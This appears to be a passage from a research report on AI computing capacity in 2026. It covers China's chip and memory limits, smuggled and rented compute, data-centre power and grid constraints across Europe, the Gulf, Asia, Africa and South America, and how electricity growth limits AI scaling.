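At the end of 2025, China had about 11.5% of the world's AI computing measured in gigawatts but only 5% measured in H100-equivalents, so a gigawatt there supported about 0.4 times as much computing as a gigawatt elsewhere. The ratio between Horinger and Colossus 2 is also 0.4, but the match is partly coincidence, because China's stock includes many Nvidia chips and other countries still run older ones.

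The 5% comes from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), which covers Nvidia, AMD and Huawei chips sold to customers in mainland China. The figure leaves out smuggled chips, chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, and chips made by smaller Chinese companies.

Counting smuggled chips substantially raises the estimate of China's share of AI compute. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled into China through 2025, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Adding the median to the 1.16 million that Chinese companies officially own gives 1.8 million, or about 9% of the roughly 20 million sold worldwide since 2022. Epoch AI's *AI chips*, which uses customs records and domestic production to estimate where chips end up, gives a similar Chinese share of 10% and an American share of 72%.

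Including smuggled chips would raise China's share of the world's AI computing to 9% and its share of the power from 11.5% to about 15%. The power figure assumes that smuggled chips use as much electricity as H100s, which comes to about 1.2 GW with cooling and other equipment. The gap between the two shares is smaller than in the official count because smuggled Nvidia chips are more efficient than most of the chips China can buy legally.

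Including rented chips raises the total further. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* reports an estimate of 2.7 million H100-equivalents from counting chips, including smuggled ones and access to Western clouds, and 2.8 million from estimating how much computing Chinese AI companies need. Those totals measure what Chinese companies can use. The 9–10% figure is more suitable for comparing live capacity by region, because a rented chip in Southeast Asia draws power there.

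### Limits on Chinese chips

The tightest limit at present is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips placed beside the processor. Leading AI chips rely on it because a processor sits idle when data arrives too slowly. Chinese firms stockpiled more than 10 million foreign HBM stacks before US export controls took effect in December 2024. The stockpile was enough for 1–2 million Ascend chips, and Epoch AI expects it to run out in 2026. China's largest memory maker, CXMT, is only starting to produce HBM in volume.

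Epoch AI's estimate of Huawei's output in 2026 shows how much depends on memory:

| Chip | Units | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory, probably Chinese |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Stockpiled or smuggled foreign HBM |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM |

These 1.5 million chips have about as much computing power as 880,000 H100s, less than 4% of Nvidia's expected output. At Horinger's 1.5 kW per chip, running all of them would take about 2.3 GW of IT power. With cooling, the total would be 3 GW, or 4% of the average output of the wind and solar capacity that China added in 2025. Electricity therefore does not limit the use of Huawei's chips.

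The second limit is the manufacturing process. American export controls keep the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon, out of China. SMIC, which makes Huawei's chips, fits about 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, compared with 224 million for the process that the Taiwanese company TSMC will use for Rubin, Nvidia's next generation of chips. Denser processes generally allow more computing for the same power.

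SMIC's process also makes large chips expensive, because a bigger piece of silicon is more likely to contain a defect. Many of the 910C's processors reportedly came from TSMC, but the 950 relies much more on SMIC, so Huawei used smaller pieces of silicon for it. As a result, the 950 has only about half an H100's 8-bit performance, which is less than the 910C's.

Computing per megawatt could fall at Horinger, where Epoch AI expects a building with 950DTs to open in early 2028. The building would add about 37,000 H100-equivalents on 135 MW, or 274 per MW. The comparison slightly understates the 950's performance, because the chip runs twice as fast at 4-bit precision, which some AI models can use. But Nvidia's B300 performs almost seven times as many 4-bit operations as the 950.

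Chinese developers get less computing from these chips in practice because Huawei's software, CANN, is less mature than Nvidia's CUDA and harder to use. The Chinese AI company DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips but could not complete a training run, even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia. H100-equivalents measure peak performance, so they probably overstate what Chinese chips deliver.

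Memory should become less of a problem as CXMT expands. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM as Huawei in 2026 and will have 11 times as much in 2028, counting only Chinese-made HBM for Huawei. Over the same period, Nvidia's lead in computing per gigabyte of memory grows from 2.7 to 9 times. Multiplying the two ratios puts Nvidia's total computing output at about 200 times Huawei's in 2026 and 100 times in 2028, so more memory alone will not be enough for Huawei to catch up.

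### Imported and rented chips

China could fill the gap with imports if both governments allowed it. Since December 2025, the United States has permitted sales of Nvidia's H200, which has about the same peak performance as an H100. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* argues that three million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing than it could produce at home until 2028 or 2029. But only about 40,000 had entered mainland China by November 2026, according to Grunewald's *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (2026). Hart reports that Chinese buyers avoid US chips even where licences exist, so American licensing is not the only obstacle.

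Chinese companies have also rented Nvidia chips in other countries. Such rentals were generally legal if neither the chips' owner nor its parent company had its headquarters in China. Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company, reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, worth $4.6 billion, between 2023 and November 2025. It rented chips in Southeast Asia to Alibaba and other Chinese companies. US officials suspect that some of its chips ended up in China, which Megaspeed denies. Grunewald estimates that smuggled and rented chips together make up almost half of the AI computing available to Chinese companies.

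A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 restricts this route. Companies now need a licence for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies (Morrison Foerster, 2026, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*). The effect is hard to predict because nobody knows how much computing power Chinese companies rent this way. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* gives a range of 670,000 to 9 million H100-equivalents. The upper figure would be several times all the AI computing power located in China, so the true amount is probably much nearer the lower one.

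If the rule works, it will reduce the computing that Chinese companies can use without directly changing China's live capacity. It should also increase demand for Huawei's already scarce chips. Huawei has shelved plans to sell its AI systems abroad because demand in China exceeds supply (Shilov, 2026, *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*).

### How China could catch up

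Huawei's main answer to its weaker chips is to connect more of them. Its CloudMatrix system links 384 Ascend chips so that they can work almost as one machine, while Nvidia's equivalent links 72. Using the figures for Horinger and Colossus 2:

| System | Computing | IT power |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei CloudMatrix, 384 chips | about 290 H100-equivalents | about 580 kW |
| Nvidia, 72 chips | about 180 H100-equivalents | about 150 kW |

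Huawei's system does 1.6 times as much computing for nearly four times the power. That makes sense in a country with spare electricity, but the system also uses five times as many chips, which China is short of.

Huawei's next systems are much larger. One with 8,192 chips is due at the end of 2026, and one with 15,488 is due a year later. Shilov gives 120 exaFLOPS for the larger one. If that refers to 4-bit precision, each chip would perform about 7.7 × 10¹⁵ operations per second, nearly four times as many as the 950 and more than half as many as Nvidia's B300. Nvidia will have moved on to newer chips by then. Systems this large cannot give every chip a full-speed connection to every other, so performance will depend on how well software keeps related work on closely connected chips. Huawei has not published the measurements needed to judge this.

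Peak arithmetic speed also understates the Ascend chips' performance on some work. When an AI model generates text, its speed often depends on how fast the chip can read from memory. The 950DT reads memory at half the B300's speed and may cost about half as much, so the two could offer about the same memory speed per dollar.

Software shows signs of progress too. The delivery company Meituan claims to have trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese chips, according to Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*. If the claim is true, the problems that stopped DeepSeek's R2 run were not permanent. Heavy use by Chinese AI companies should also help Huawei find and fix faults.

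Reports of gigawatt-scale Chinese sites need more caution. Gerke reports in *Huawei Ascend 950DT* that DeepSeek is planning a cluster of that size, and Hart describes a plan for 160,000 Ascend 950DTs at a new site in Inner Mongolia. Those chips would need about 290 MW of IT power, at the power per chip that Epoch AI projects for Horinger's 950DT building, and would provide around 80,000 H100-equivalents, about the same as Horinger today. A full gigawatt would require several times as many chips, and 160,000 is already half of Epoch AI's estimate for 950DT production in 2026.

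China's electricity would become a major advantage if chip production grew much faster. Epoch AI calculates that Huawei could make 12–18 million H100-equivalents in 2030 under an optimistic scenario for Chinese memory production. At Horinger's efficiency, those chips would need 25–38 GW of IT power, or 33–49 GW with cooling at a PUE of 1.3. The wind and solar capacity China added in 2025 alone should generate more than that on average. A contributor to the LessWrong discussion *Serving LLM on Huawei CloudMatrix* thinks China has a serious chance of overtaking the United States after 2030 if it masters advanced lithography while American companies run short of power.

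Both conditions would have to hold, and the first looks unlikely before 2030. Even in the optimistic scenario, Huawei would produce only 12–18% of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce in 2028. Nvidia claims that Rubin will deliver 5.4 times as much performance per megawatt as its current chips. If American data centres get even half that improvement, they could more than double their computing without extra power, while Huawei would still be using a less efficient manufacturing process.

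## Growth in Europe, the Gulf and the rest of Asia

The live-capacity totals for EMEA and APAC combine places with very different growth prospects. Cushman & Wakefield puts the average wait for a large grid connection in APAC at only 2.7 years, but developers in inner Tokyo can wait up to ten years. In EMEA, capacity in Dublin has almost stopped growing, while companies in the Gulf have announced many times more capacity than they now run.

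In both Europe and Asia, the oldest hubs are short of power or land, so developers have looked elsewhere. This shift has gone further in Asia. Johor, a Malaysian state across a narrow strait from Singapore, had 1,110 MW of live capacity in mid-2026, more than Finland, Madrid and Milan combined. A company that can't get space in Singapore can build in Johor and stay close to its customers. Europe's alternative sites are much farther from the old hubs, and some also have congested grids.

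### Europe's old hubs

London, Dublin, Frankfurt, Paris and Amsterdam had 4.8 GW of live capacity in 2025, or 45% of Europe's total. London is the largest of the five. In Slough and Hayes, the main data-centre districts west of the city, a new grid connection can take from five to more than ten years, according to Knight Frank. Six of the large substations that supply west London need upgrades to the transmission network. The work at all six is now due in 2037, though at Ealing it was previously due in 2025. Some upgrades to the local wires should finish by 2029, but the transmission network will still limit how much power they can deliver.

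Developers have moved to other parts of London, such as Park Royal, where Knight Frank expects capacity to nearly triple between 2025 and 2027. The British government has overturned local refusals of two data centres on protected green-belt land. One of those approvals, at Court Lane, faces a legal challenge, and the government has conceded that a court may quash it.

Data centres used 23% of Ireland's electricity in 2025. The grid operator, EirGrid, has restricted new connections around Dublin since 2021. The energy regulator has since set conditions for connections above 10 megavolt-amperes (roughly 10 MW). The developer must provide enough generation on site or nearby to match the connection's full capacity, and Irish renewable energy must match 80% of the site's yearly electricity use.

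Pure Data Centres is one of the first companies to build under these conditions. It is developing 110 MW of gas generation, with batteries, for a Dublin campus that will eventually have 54 MW. If the 54 MW is IT power and the PUE is 1.3, the site needs 70 MW, so the plant exceeds demand by 57%, within the 30–70% margin that the IEA gives for on-site generation. Dublin's growth now depends on how fast developers can build power stations as well as data centres. The city had 1,266 MW of live capacity in 2025 and 1,254 MW in mid-2026, a difference small enough that it could be a correction to the data.

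Amsterdam has limited data-centre growth mainly through planning rules. In 2019 the authorities barred new data centres for a year unless they had prior approval. Amsterdam and neighbouring Haarlemmermeer later adopted stricter tests in eight designated areas, where developers must show that the market needs the space. Live capacity grew by 17% a year before a second moratorium in 2022 and by 9% a year afterwards. The eight projects under construction, which total 95 MW, all extend existing sites.

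Knight Frank puts Amsterdam's data-centre capacity at 582 MW in 2025 and 829 MW in mid-2026. The city had too little under construction to add nearly 250 MW in six months, so the higher figure probably covers a wider area.

Germany's Energy Efficiency Act regulates how data centres in Frankfurt and elsewhere operate:

- **Cooling and overhead:** new sites must reach a PUE of 1.2, and existing ones must improve to between 1.3 and 1.5.
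- **Waste heat:** operators must recover 10% of it from 2026 and 20% by 2028, and offer it at cost to nearby users.
- **Electricity:** large sites must buy 50% of their power from unsubsidised renewables from 2024, and 100% by 2027.

Hyperscalers' average PUE is already below 1.2, but colocation companies need to improve more. The heat rule also works only where a nearby heating network or factory can take the heat. Still, Frankfurt's live capacity rose from 868 MW in 2025 to 980 MW in mid-2026, so German efficiency rules seem to have restricted growth much less than the Irish connection rules. The shortage of sites and power is a bigger obstacle in Frankfurt, where only 1.6% of colocation space is vacant.

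Paris has plenty of electricity, about 70% of it nuclear, and an expanding transmission network. Developers proposed a record 1.3 GW of new capacity there in 2025. A few very large projects account for much of it, above all a campus planned by the French AI company Mistral. Operating capacity was about 700 MW in mid-2026, much the same as in 2025.

### The Nordics, Iberia and Milan

Polifke lists Helsinki, Oslo, Madrid, Milan, Stockholm and Zaragoza among the EMEA markets that rank ahead of Frankfurt. So far, the shift is mainly in planned capacity. Finland, Madrid and Milan together had 866 MW of live capacity in mid-2026, less than Frankfurt alone. Their combined pipeline is 11.5 GW, 13 times their live capacity. The five old hubs have a pipeline of 13.5 GW, 2.6 times their live capacity.

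Finland has the strongest case for growth. Businesses there pay about 8.6 pence per kWh for electricity, roughly half the price in Paris. The cool climate reduces the power needed for cooling, and district heating networks can take the waste heat. Finland has 29 of Europe's 183 existing and planned data centres with more than 100 MW of IT power, second only to the United Kingdom. Google, Microsoft and the neocloud Nebius are all expanding there. But Finland had only 417 MW live in mid-2026, against a pipeline of 7.5 GW.

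Spain also has a lot of low-carbon power, but more than 80% of the connection points on its grid are full. Since March 2026, anyone with a permit to draw power has had to pay a monthly charge until their site opens. The charge should discourage speculative requests, but it doesn't add grid capacity. Some developers avoid the queue by working with energy companies that already have connections. In one joint venture, the utility Iberdrola provides land, a grid connection and renewable power, and Echelon builds and runs the data centre. The first site, with 144 MW of IT power, should open before 2030.

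Milan has even more grid-connection requests than Madrid relative to what it can build. Italy's grid operator has received requests for more than 82 GW and approved almost 50 GW, but developers have signed connection contracts for only about 730 MW, less than 1% of the capacity requested. Italy introduced a single permit process with a ten-month limit in February 2026. Faster permits won't help if tenants are scarce, and colocation leasing in Milan fell from 165 MW in 2024 to 69 MW in 2025. Madrid and Milan can therefore relieve the old hubs only slowly.

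AI computing has shifted to northern Europe more clearly than data centres in general. Most of Europe's AI capacity is in the Nordic countries, according to Europe 2031, which forecasts around 2 GW of AI capacity on the continent by the end of 2026. It estimates Europe's share of world AI capacity at roughly 5%, down from 6–7% in early 2025.

Europe's share has probably fallen further. The world had about 30 GW at the start of 2026, so a 5% share would have been 1.5 GW. Europe 2031 estimates that world capacity is growing 2.2-fold a year. At that rate it would reach 66 GW by the end of 2026, and Europe's 2 GW would be 3% of the total. The true share could be higher, because the European figure may miss AI chips in ordinary cloud buildings.

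Some customers also give cloud companies a reason to stay near the old hubs. In January 2026, Amazon opened a separate cloud in the German state of Brandenburg for European customers, to meet EU rules on where companies keep data. Google has removed Norway, Austria and Greece from its list of upcoming cloud regions (groups of data centres that serve one area), according to S&P Global's *Hyperscalers continue global data center expansion despite geopolitical tensions* (2026).

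#### Public programmes

The European Union's main plan for catching up is its AI gigafactories programme. In 2025 the European Commission set out to raise €20 billion of public and private money for up to five sites, each with around 100,000 advanced AI chips. If the sites used 2.1 kW per chip, as the Nvidia hardware at Colossus 2 does, each would need about 210 MW of IT power. All five would need about 1 GW, roughly the size of Amazon's New Carlisle campus.

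The Commission received 76 expressions of interest in gigafactories in 2025 but chose no sites that year. Carnegie's model allows 42 months from project approval to the first running chips in Germany. At that pace, a new site approved in 2026 would open in 2029 or 2030, so the programme is unlikely to add any live capacity by the end of 2026. A gigafactory in an existing building, or in a country with faster construction, could open sooner.

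Britain has a separate programme of AI Growth Zones, where the government aims to speed up planning and grid access. Knight Frank warns that rising power costs and slow permits could hold these zones back too.

### The Gulf's plans

The five Gulf markets that Knight Frank lists had only 629 MW of live capacity in mid-2026, less than Paris:

- United Arab Emirates (UAE): 404 MW
- Riyadh, Saudi Arabia: 90 MW
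- Dammam, Saudi Arabia: 59 MW
- Qatar: 47 MW
- Bahrain: 29 MW

These figures are approximate. Knight Frank's forecast report gives 434 MW for Abu Dhabi alone in 2025, more than its later figure for the whole UAE.

Companies have announced more than 14 GW of data centres in the Middle East and North Africa in 18 months. Most of the announcements came from new companies and national telecoms operators. Knight Frank expects total supply to reach only about 5 GW by the end of the decade because it doesn't expect enough demand for more, and its forecast doesn't account for the war. The Middle East had 1.2 GW in 2025, so reaching 5 GW would mean building about 3.8 GW, or just over a quarter of what companies have announced. In October 2026 the Gulf's pipeline was still almost entirely at the design stage, according to MEED's *Gulf data centre ambitions face delivery test* (2026), even though the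 region has the land, power and money.

The largest project is the UAE–US AI Campus in Abu Dhabi, which the two countries' presidents unveiled in May 2025. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) describes a 1 GW data centre as the first part of a 5 GW campus. The Emirati AI company G42 leads the project. The first gigawatt, called Stargate UAE, will cost $30 billion, and G42's partners include OpenAI, Oracle and Nvidia. To get access to Nvidia's chips, the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and invest in American data centres.

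At full capacity, the UAE's 5 GW campus could use power equal to a quarter of the country's current demand, according to *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (Zanon, 2026). In Texas, 5 GW would be about 6% of record peak demand. The UAE can provide land, permits and power for a campus quickly, but it would have to expand its whole electricity system to support several of this size.

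None of the UAE-US AI campus was live in early December 2026. Khazna, G42's data-centre company, had finished the two buildings for the first 200 MW and was starting to commission them, which involves testing the power and cooling systems before opening, according to Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus*. MEED's *Khazna completes works on 300MW UAE AI data centres* (2026) reports that Khazna was also preparing to hand over a 100 MW site in Ajman. Once these 300 MW are live, the UAE's live capacity will be about three-quarters higher than in mid-2026.

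Saudi Arabia is further from its goals. Its state investment fund launched an AI company, HUMAIN, in 2025 with goals of 1.9 GW by 2030 and 6.6 GW by 2034. Riyadh and Dammam, the two Saudi markets that Knight Frank describes in detail, had 149 MW between them in mid-2026. HUMAIN's 2030 goal is nearly 13 times that total, and the company does not own all of the existing capacity. HUMAIN's projects have already made it harder for other developers in Riyadh to get power, especially at high voltage.

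### Effects of the 2026 war

In early March 2026, soon after the war between the United States and Iran began, drones hit two Amazon data centres in the UAE, and a nearby strike damaged a third in Bahrain. All three went offline, disrupting banks, payment services and delivery apps across the region (Fortune, 2026). Amazon moved customers' work to other regions, and its Gulf services were still disrupted in September. Counts of live capacity in mid-2026 may therefore include some halls that were not working.

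In April Iran's armed forces also threatened Stargate UAE, which is near Al Dhafra Air Base. The base hosts American troops and came under attack during the war. Six people familiar with the project told Reuters that the UAE was revising its plans, according to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). The first phase would go ahead with some extra protection, but later phases would probably be spread across the country. Officials were considering missile and drone interceptors, blast-resistant concrete and underground halls. G42 said work was progressing as planned.

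Spreading the sites out would limit the damage from a single attack. But each site would need its own substation and backup systems, so the UAE could lose some of the speed and savings of building everything in one place.

A war-insurance policy in the Gulf that once cost $1 million would now cost $20 million, based on the increase reported in Semafor's *The cost of ‘war insurance’ in the Gulf has risen 1,900%*. Insurers still have an estimated $50 billion of Middle East policies at the old prices, so many owners may not pay the full increase until they renew. Data-centre owners cannot move their buildings out of danger, as shipping companies can with tankers.

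Reports differed on how much the war was slowing investment. The Next Web's *The Gulf was supposed to power the AI boom* reported that companies were pausing decisions on Gulf AI projects nearly three months after the fighting began. Law360's *How Iran War Is Complicating Middle East Data Center Deals* found that investment had continued, but that negotiators were looking much harder at force majeure clauses, which excuse a company from obligations it cannot meet because of events outside its control. Soliman (2026), in *The Impact of the Iran War on the Gulf’s Grand AI Plans*, rejected the view that the strikes had ended the region's ambitions.

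So far, the first phase in Abu Dhabi supports Soliman's view. Khazna finished the buildings 19 months after the groundbreaking, and Carnegie's default estimate for the UAE, which leaves out the war, is 22 months from approval to the first running chips. If commissioning takes about three months, the war will have caused little delay. But Khazna started this phase well before the fighting, when the risk and insurance costs were much lower, so its progress is weak evidence about the other 4 GW.

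### Singapore and Johor

Singapore has 1,118 MW of live capacity on 745 square kilometres of land. Its data centres use 7% of the country's electricity, and the hot, humid climate makes them harder to cool. The government stopped approving new ones in 2019. Since lifting that moratorium in 2022, it has allocated new capacity through competitions. The first, in 2023, gave 80 MW to four operators. The second opened in December 2025 with at least 200 MW available. Applicants must achieve a PUE of 1.25 or lower and get at least half their energy from renewable sources. Growth in live capacity has slowed from 21% a year before the moratorium to under 5% since 2022.

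Much of the demand that Singapore turned away went to Johor, which has cheaper land and more power. Johor's live capacity rose by 124% during 2025, from 400 MW to 897 MW, according to Cushman & Wakefield figures published by Humphreys (2026). The Real Deal reports that CBRE puts the growth at only 53%. If Johor ended the year with 897 MW, CBRE's rate implies that it started with about 586 MW. The estimates may differ because Cushman & Wakefield's 400 MW left out some sites that were already running.

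Johor made up a large part of APAC's growth in 2025. The region added a little over 1.5 GW that year, according to Cushman & Wakefield. Johor's share was about a third if it started from 400 MW, or about a fifth if it started from 586 MW. Johor added roughly another 215 MW in the first half of 2026, slightly more than the minimum on offer in Singapore's whole second competition.

Johor still has room to grow, with 8.5 GW in its pipeline and only 0.7% of its colocation space vacant. Malaysia has tightened the approval of power supplies to keep out speculative projects, and it changed its electricity tariffs in July 2025. Knight Frank calculates that a 50 MW site running at full load could pay up to 260 million ringgit a year, over 120 million more than before, nearly doubling its electricity bill. In Carnegie's model of an American AI site, doubling the electricity price reduces the site's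 value by about 4%, so the new tariff probably reduces Johor's advantage without removing it.

#### American chip rules

US export rules are a more serious risk for Johor. In January 2025 the US government announced the AI Diffusion Framework, which would have capped exports of advanced chips to most countries, including Malaysia. It dropped the framework that May, and Knight Frank expected this to renew hyperscalers' interest in APAC. But the US licensing rule of November 2026 now covers advanced chips in data centres that supply a lot of computing to Chinese companies.

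The new rule doesn't reduce Johor's live capacity directly, because an empty hall still counts as live. But a Chinese AI company has little reason to lease a hall it can't fill with Nvidia chips. The effect depends on how much of Johor's capacity serves such companies.

Megaspeed reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips. Including servers and networking, they would need about 160 MW of IT power if all were H100s (1.2 kW each), or about 290 MW if all were newer models (2.1 kW each). That equals 15–26% of Johor's live capacity, although the chips may not all be there.

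Other tenants could probably take over some of the space, since little is vacant. The rule is more likely to delay planned data centres, because developers who were counting on Chinese customers will have to find new ones before lenders will finance their buildings.

### Japan and South Korea

Tokyo had 1,473 MW of live capacity in mid-2026, slightly more than London. The wait for power can reach ten years in the inner city, and new suburbs have delays too. The utility TEPCO has built a substation in Inzai, a data-centre district east of Tokyo, and is adding transformers there until 2027. Even so, the telecoms company NTT doesn't expect to open the first part of its 200 MW campus in the area before 2030, because it is waiting for grid connections.

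Amazon, Microsoft, Oracle and Google have committed $43 billion to Japan. Construction in Tokyo costs about $17 million per MW, excluding computing equipment, which makes up 70–80% of the initial cost of an AI site. If the companies spent all $43 billion on AI sites at Tokyo prices, they would get about 500 to 760 MW, between a third and half of what the city has now. Grid connections limit growth more than money does for now, but Tokyo would also need much more money to match the growth of a large American market.

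Seoul had 738 MW of data-centre capacity in operation in mid-2026. Since November 2025 South Korea has tested whether the grid can support each large site, using a scoring system designed to steer data centres away from the capital. Developers have filed 195 applications for the Seoul area, totalling 20 GW, and only four have passed. Knight Frank puts the approval rate there at 21%, which implies that officials had decided only about 19 of the applications. The rate elsewhere in the country is 71%.

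Residents have also blocked projects around Seoul, where 16 were suspended or cancelled between 2021 and 2024. SK Group and Amazon plan to build a 1 GW AI site in the south-eastern city of Ulsan, well away from the capital.

### India and Australia

India's seven largest markets had 1,789 MW of live capacity in mid-2026, up 11% in six months, according to Cushman & Wakefield figures in IANS's *India's data center capacity surges to 1,789 MW in Jan-June* (2026). About 70% of the new capacity was in Mumbai, which now has 890 MW. India has about 825,000 people for every megawatt of capacity, compared with about 9,000 in the United States.

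Large sites are hard to find in central Mumbai, so developers are building on the outskirts, where they have to wait for new substations and transmission lines. Hyderabad has more land but similar delays, and the operator CtrlS is including its own substation, expandable to 900 MW, in a campus there. Cushman & Wakefield found 14.9% of Indian colocation space empty, so demand is less certain.

Melbourne's live capacity rose from 119 MW in 2020 to 443 MW in mid-2026. CBRE measured growth of 37% in 2025, the second-fastest in Asia-Pacific after Johor. AI companies and their cloud providers drive much of the demand. In the first part of 2026 they leased more than 400 MW at three Melbourne sites, almost as much as the city's live capacity. Only 127 MW was under construction, so most of those tenants will have to wait.

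Grid connections are becoming the main constraint in Melbourne. Another 1.5 GW of data centres in the state of Victoria is at the application stage, and 0.7 GW has reached the last stage before registration and testing. Regulators are writing common technical standards for large users, which could shorten the connection process. Sydney's data-centre market is larger, at 779 MW in 2025, but has historically had more trouble with grid capacity.

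### Why APAC has so much empty space

About 10.3% of colocation space in Asia-Pacific is vacant, but the rate is much lower in the cities where most of this growth is happening. It is 0.7% in Johor, 1.3% in Seoul, 3.5% in Melbourne, 5.0% in Singapore and 5.8% in Tokyo. Hyderabad, Jakarta and Bangkok are all above 20%.

The nine APAC cities in Knight Frank's atlas have an average vacancy of 5.5%, weighted by live capacity. None of them is in mainland China, so empty data halls there may account for much of the regional rate. The comparison is rough because firms define vacancy differently. Knight Frank puts Mumbai's vacancy at 4.8%, far below Cushman & Wakefield's rate for India. But a shortage of tenants is clearly not the main obstacle in Tokyo, Seoul or Singapore.

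Thailand hopes to make Bangkok a data-centre hub like Johor. It approved $27.6 billion of digital projects in the first three months of 2026, more than in all of 2025. The country's ten largest operators have built or planned 3.9 GW, but only 39 MW, or 1%, is operating. Jakarta also has large plans and empty space, and its 35 colocation companies have only 267 MW between them.

### Africa and South America

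Africa had 410 MW of live capacity in 2025, most of it in South Africa. Reliable power has improved investment there, as the national utility, Eskom, has gone a full year without scheduled blackouts. In Nigeria, power plants with a rated output of 13.6 GW deliver only about 4 GW, and the grid collapsed 12 times in 2025, so data centres in Lagos have to pay for their own gas, solar, batteries and diesel. Finance was an obstacle in Kenya, where Microsoft and G42 planned a $1 billion campus but wanted the government to guarantee demand. The government has paused the project, which could eventually have needed up to 1 GW on a grid with just over 3.3 GW. But spare power alone doesn't attract data centres. Egypt has almost 60 GW of generating capacity, yet Cairo has only 14 MW of live data-centre capacity.

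South America had 866 MW of live data-centre capacity in 2025, about as much as Frankfurt. Developers have announced sites of 1.5 GW and 1 GW in Brazil, together nearly three times the continent's live capacity. Borrowing is expensive, with Brazil's central bank holding its main interest rate at 15% in late 2025. Power reliability is also a concern after a blackout hit most of Chile in February 2025. Water can be a problem too. In Uruguay, Google switched a planned data centre from water to air cooling after protests during a drought, and later removed the country from its list of upcoming cloud regions.

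### Capacity and constraints by place

Live capacity in the table is Knight Frank's figure for mid-2026 unless marked otherwise. For most cities, six-month growth is the change from Knight Frank's 2025 figure, so it includes corrections as well as new buildings. Seoul's rise of a third is probably partly a correction.

| Place | Live capacity | Growth | Main constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| London | 1,467 MW | 5% in six months | Transmission upgrades due in 2037 |
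| Dublin | 1,254 MW | About zero in six months | Developers must provide generation |
| Frankfurt | 980 MW | 13% in six months | Few sites and little spare power |
| Amsterdam | 582–829 MW | 9% a year since 2022 | Planning restrictions |
| Paris | 696 MW | About zero in six months | Dependence on a few large projects |
| Finland | 417 MW | – | Most projects still at the planning stage |
| Madrid | 263 MW | Little change in six months | Full grid connection points |
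| Milan | 186 MW | Zero in six months | Grid connections and weak leasing |
| UAE | 404 MW | 300 MW close to opening in December 2026 | War risk |
| Riyadh | 90 MW | 14% in six months | Access to high-voltage power |
| Singapore | 1,118 MW | Under 5% a year since 2022 | Government limits on new capacity |
| Johor | 1,110 MW | 24% in six months (Cushman & Wakefield) | Power approvals and US chip licences |
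| Tokyo | 1,473 MW | 19% in six months | Grid waits of up to ten years |
| Seoul | 738 MW | 33% in six months | Grid tests and local opposition |
| India, seven markets | 1,789 MW (Cushman & Wakefield) | 11% in six months | Substations and transmission lines |
| Melbourne | 443 MW | 12% in six months | Grid connections |
| Africa | 410 MW (2025) | 7% in six months in Johannesburg | Unreliable power and finance |
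| South America | 866 MW (2025) | 36% forecast for 2026 | Finance, reliability and water |

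## How far electricity limits the pace of AI scaling

Long waits for power delay data centres in most large markets, but AI computing would keep growing even if electrical capacity grew more slowly. Newer chips do more computing per watt, and companies can divide training among several sites. If power at the largest site grew by a factor of 1.5 a year instead of the recent 2.3, its computing capacity would still rise about tenfold in three years, compared with 35-fold at the recent pace. AI progress would probably slow less than computing growth, because better algorithms also contribute to it.

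### Power and computing at the largest site

A site's computing capacity is its IT power multiplied by the computing its chips do per watt, so the growth rates multiply too:

growth in computing = growth in power × growth in computing per watt

The record for IT power at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. The record for computing capacity has doubled every seven months since August 2024, by Epoch AI's estimate. Converted to yearly rates:

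- Power: 2^(12/10) = 2.3 times a year.
- Computing: 2^(12/7) = 3.3 times a year.
- Computing per watt: 3.3 ÷ 2.3 = about 1.43 times a year.

Power therefore accounts for 1.2 of the 1.7 doublings a year, or about 70% of the growth.

| Date | Site with the most computing | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | Colossus 1 | 100,000 |
| February 2025 | Colossus 1 | 200,000 |
| June 2025 | New Carlisle | 300,000 |
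| October 2025 | Fairwater Atlanta | 370,000 |
| December 2025 | New Carlisle | 470,000 |
| March 2026 | New Carlisle | 690,000 |
| May 2026 | Prometheus | 760,000 |
| November 2026 | Colossus 2 | 1,475,000 |

Epoch AI published the seven-month figure in June 2026, and the trend has held since then.

The efficiency gain of 1.43 is less certain. Rounding in the two doubling times means it could be anywhere from about 1.3 to 1.6. The records for power and computing can also belong to different sites. In early November 2026, New Carlisle had the most power and Colossus 2 the most computing. If the power record doubled every ten months to reach Colossus 2's present 1,246 MW, it was about 170 MW in mid-2024. A site with that much power and only H100s would have had about 140,000 H100-equivalents, but the computing record was 80,000 to 100,000. The site with the most power in 2024 therefore probably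 ran less efficient chips, and some of the measured gain came from a one-off switch to better ones.

Other comparisons give lower figures:

- **Chips:** a site full of H100s has about 830 H100-equivalents per MW, and Colossus 2 has 1,184. That is a gain of about 1.17 times a year since September 2024.
- **OpenAI:** the data centres it uses grew from 0.2 GW at the end of 2023 to 1.9 GW at the end of 2025, while their computing capacity rose from about 100,000 to 1.7 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). That implies 1.34 times a year.
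- **The world:** computing capacity grew 2.6 times in one year, according to Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*. If power grew 2.2 times, as Europe 2031 estimates, efficiency rose about 1.2 times.

A reasonable range is therefore 1.2 to 1.4. The table shows what different rates of power growth would mean for the largest site after three years. The last column shows how long the site would take to reach 35 times its present computing capacity.

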